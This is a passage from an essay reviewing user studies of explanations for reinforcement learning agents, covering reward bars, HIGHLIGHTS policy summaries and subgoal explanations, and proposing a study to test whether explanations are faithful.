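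The explanations gave no consistent advantage in predicting the agent's choices, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of those decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. A longer report on the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), found that people who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. The bars showed the values the agent used to choose, so people can fail to predict an agent even from an accurate explanation.

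Explanations of single actions also depend on which moments people see. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, picks the moments automatically. It runs the agent many times and, as Admoni and colleagues describe, scores each state by how much a wrong action there would cost:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes an agent's behavior with short clips around the states with the highest scores. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids showing several similar states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people in the original study watched clips of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, and judged the agents' relative performance better from HIGHLIGHTS than from other summaries.

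A high score doesn't mark a subgoal. In the grid world, the worst action always wastes two steps, so the score is 19% of the state's value. The score rises from 0.06 at the start to 0.08 just before the key and 0.19 just before the exit. A single short clip would show the agent reaching the exit and could leave out the key.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars. They analysed answers from 127 people who judged driving agents on a simulated highway and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Each participant saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, shown as video clips or as still images with reward bars. Participants then said which of two rewards the agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane.

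| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars against clips | bars significantly better | bars significantly better |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips against random clips | no significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS significantly better |
| Reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS against bars with random moments | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Combining reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments may help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw reward bars with random moments. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence. As in Towers's survey, ratings were uninformative. People who saw reward bars were more accurate than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, but no more confident or satisfied.

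Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars, because the bars display the same rewards that the questions ask about. In Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. And because the agents used the hybrid reward architecture, the bars can give inaccurate estimates of the rewards an agent will collect. I would therefore take the result as evidence that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, but not that they can predict what it will do next.

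### The missing comparison

The closest test comparing subgoals with single actions used a planner instead of a learned policy. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, gave 105 people advice on a complex restaurant task. Some participants saw only the recommended action, some also saw the subgoal it served, and some saw how it would make later actions possible. In a car factory, for example, advice with a subgoal might be to attach the lights in order to finish the internal assembly.

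People who saw subgoals performed the task better and avoided more of the planner's bad recommendations. They also did better after the advice stopped, which suggests they had learned something about the task. This is encouraging, because someone who knows the purpose of an action can judge whether the action serves it. But the planner already had explicit subgoals, so the explanations didn't have to be inferred from its behaviour. The study also measured how well people did the task themselves rather than how well they understood the agent, which is what a study of a policy would measure.

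No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to make this comparison for a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. Recent studies ask other questions:

- Boggess and colleagues found that people answered more prediction questions correctly when explanations showed how several agents' tasks depended on one another than when they described each agent separately.
- *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people found an agent's faults more successfully when they could search for clips of particular behaviour than when they watched HIGHLIGHTS.
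- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compares an explanation with no explanation, in a study of 70 people who had to identify why an agent had failed.

The missing study would compare two kinds of explanation for the same moments of the same policy, using the same medium and about the same number of words. One group would read that the agent went up because "up" had the higher value, and another would read that it went up to fetch the key for the door. A third group would get no explanation. All three groups would predict the agent's next step, its next subgoal and its response to changes such as an open door. A hierarchical policy would be a good place to start because its log records which subtask it picked.

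### Right in familiar situations, wrong in new ones

Even if subtask explanations did clearly better in such a comparison, they might not be faithful. Suppose the agent is the wall-follower, and participants in a study predict its next step in 20 situations. In 18 of them, the key is in its usual corner. In the other two, the key is in the bottom right corner and the agent is at the start.

| Group | Usual corner (18) | Moved key (2) | Total |
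|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the agent is fetching the key | 18 right | 0 right | 90% |
| No explanation | 12 right | 1 right | 65% |

These invented numbers illustrate how an explanation can raise the average score while misleading everyone who relies on it when the key moves. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, similarly warns that relying too much on human evaluation can favor persuasive explanations over transparent ones.

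I think the fault lies in the questions, and that successful prediction in new situations is evidence of faithfulness. If people use the explanation "it is fetching the key" to predict that the agent will turn toward a moved key, and the agent does, then the explanation has correctly identified something the action depends on. This doesn't conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by human opinion, because the predictions are checked against the agent's behaviour.

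However, not every new situation is a useful test. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked people to predict an agent's actions in states that its summary had left out. This is better than asking about states they have already seen, but the agent may take the same action in a new state whether its subtask is "fetch the key" or "follow the wall".

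The study also needs a group without explanations, because people may predict the agent's behavior correctly from their own knowledge of the game. Researchers should compare participants' answers with the prediction that follows from the explanation. If that prediction is right but participants answer incorrectly, they have misunderstood the explanation or found it too hard to use. If they follow the explanation correctly and the agent does something else, the explanation is wrong.

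Passing this test would support a claim about what the agent responds to, within the range of situations tested, but it would not establish how the network produces the response. The evidence for saying that the Sokoban agent compares routes had the same limitation.
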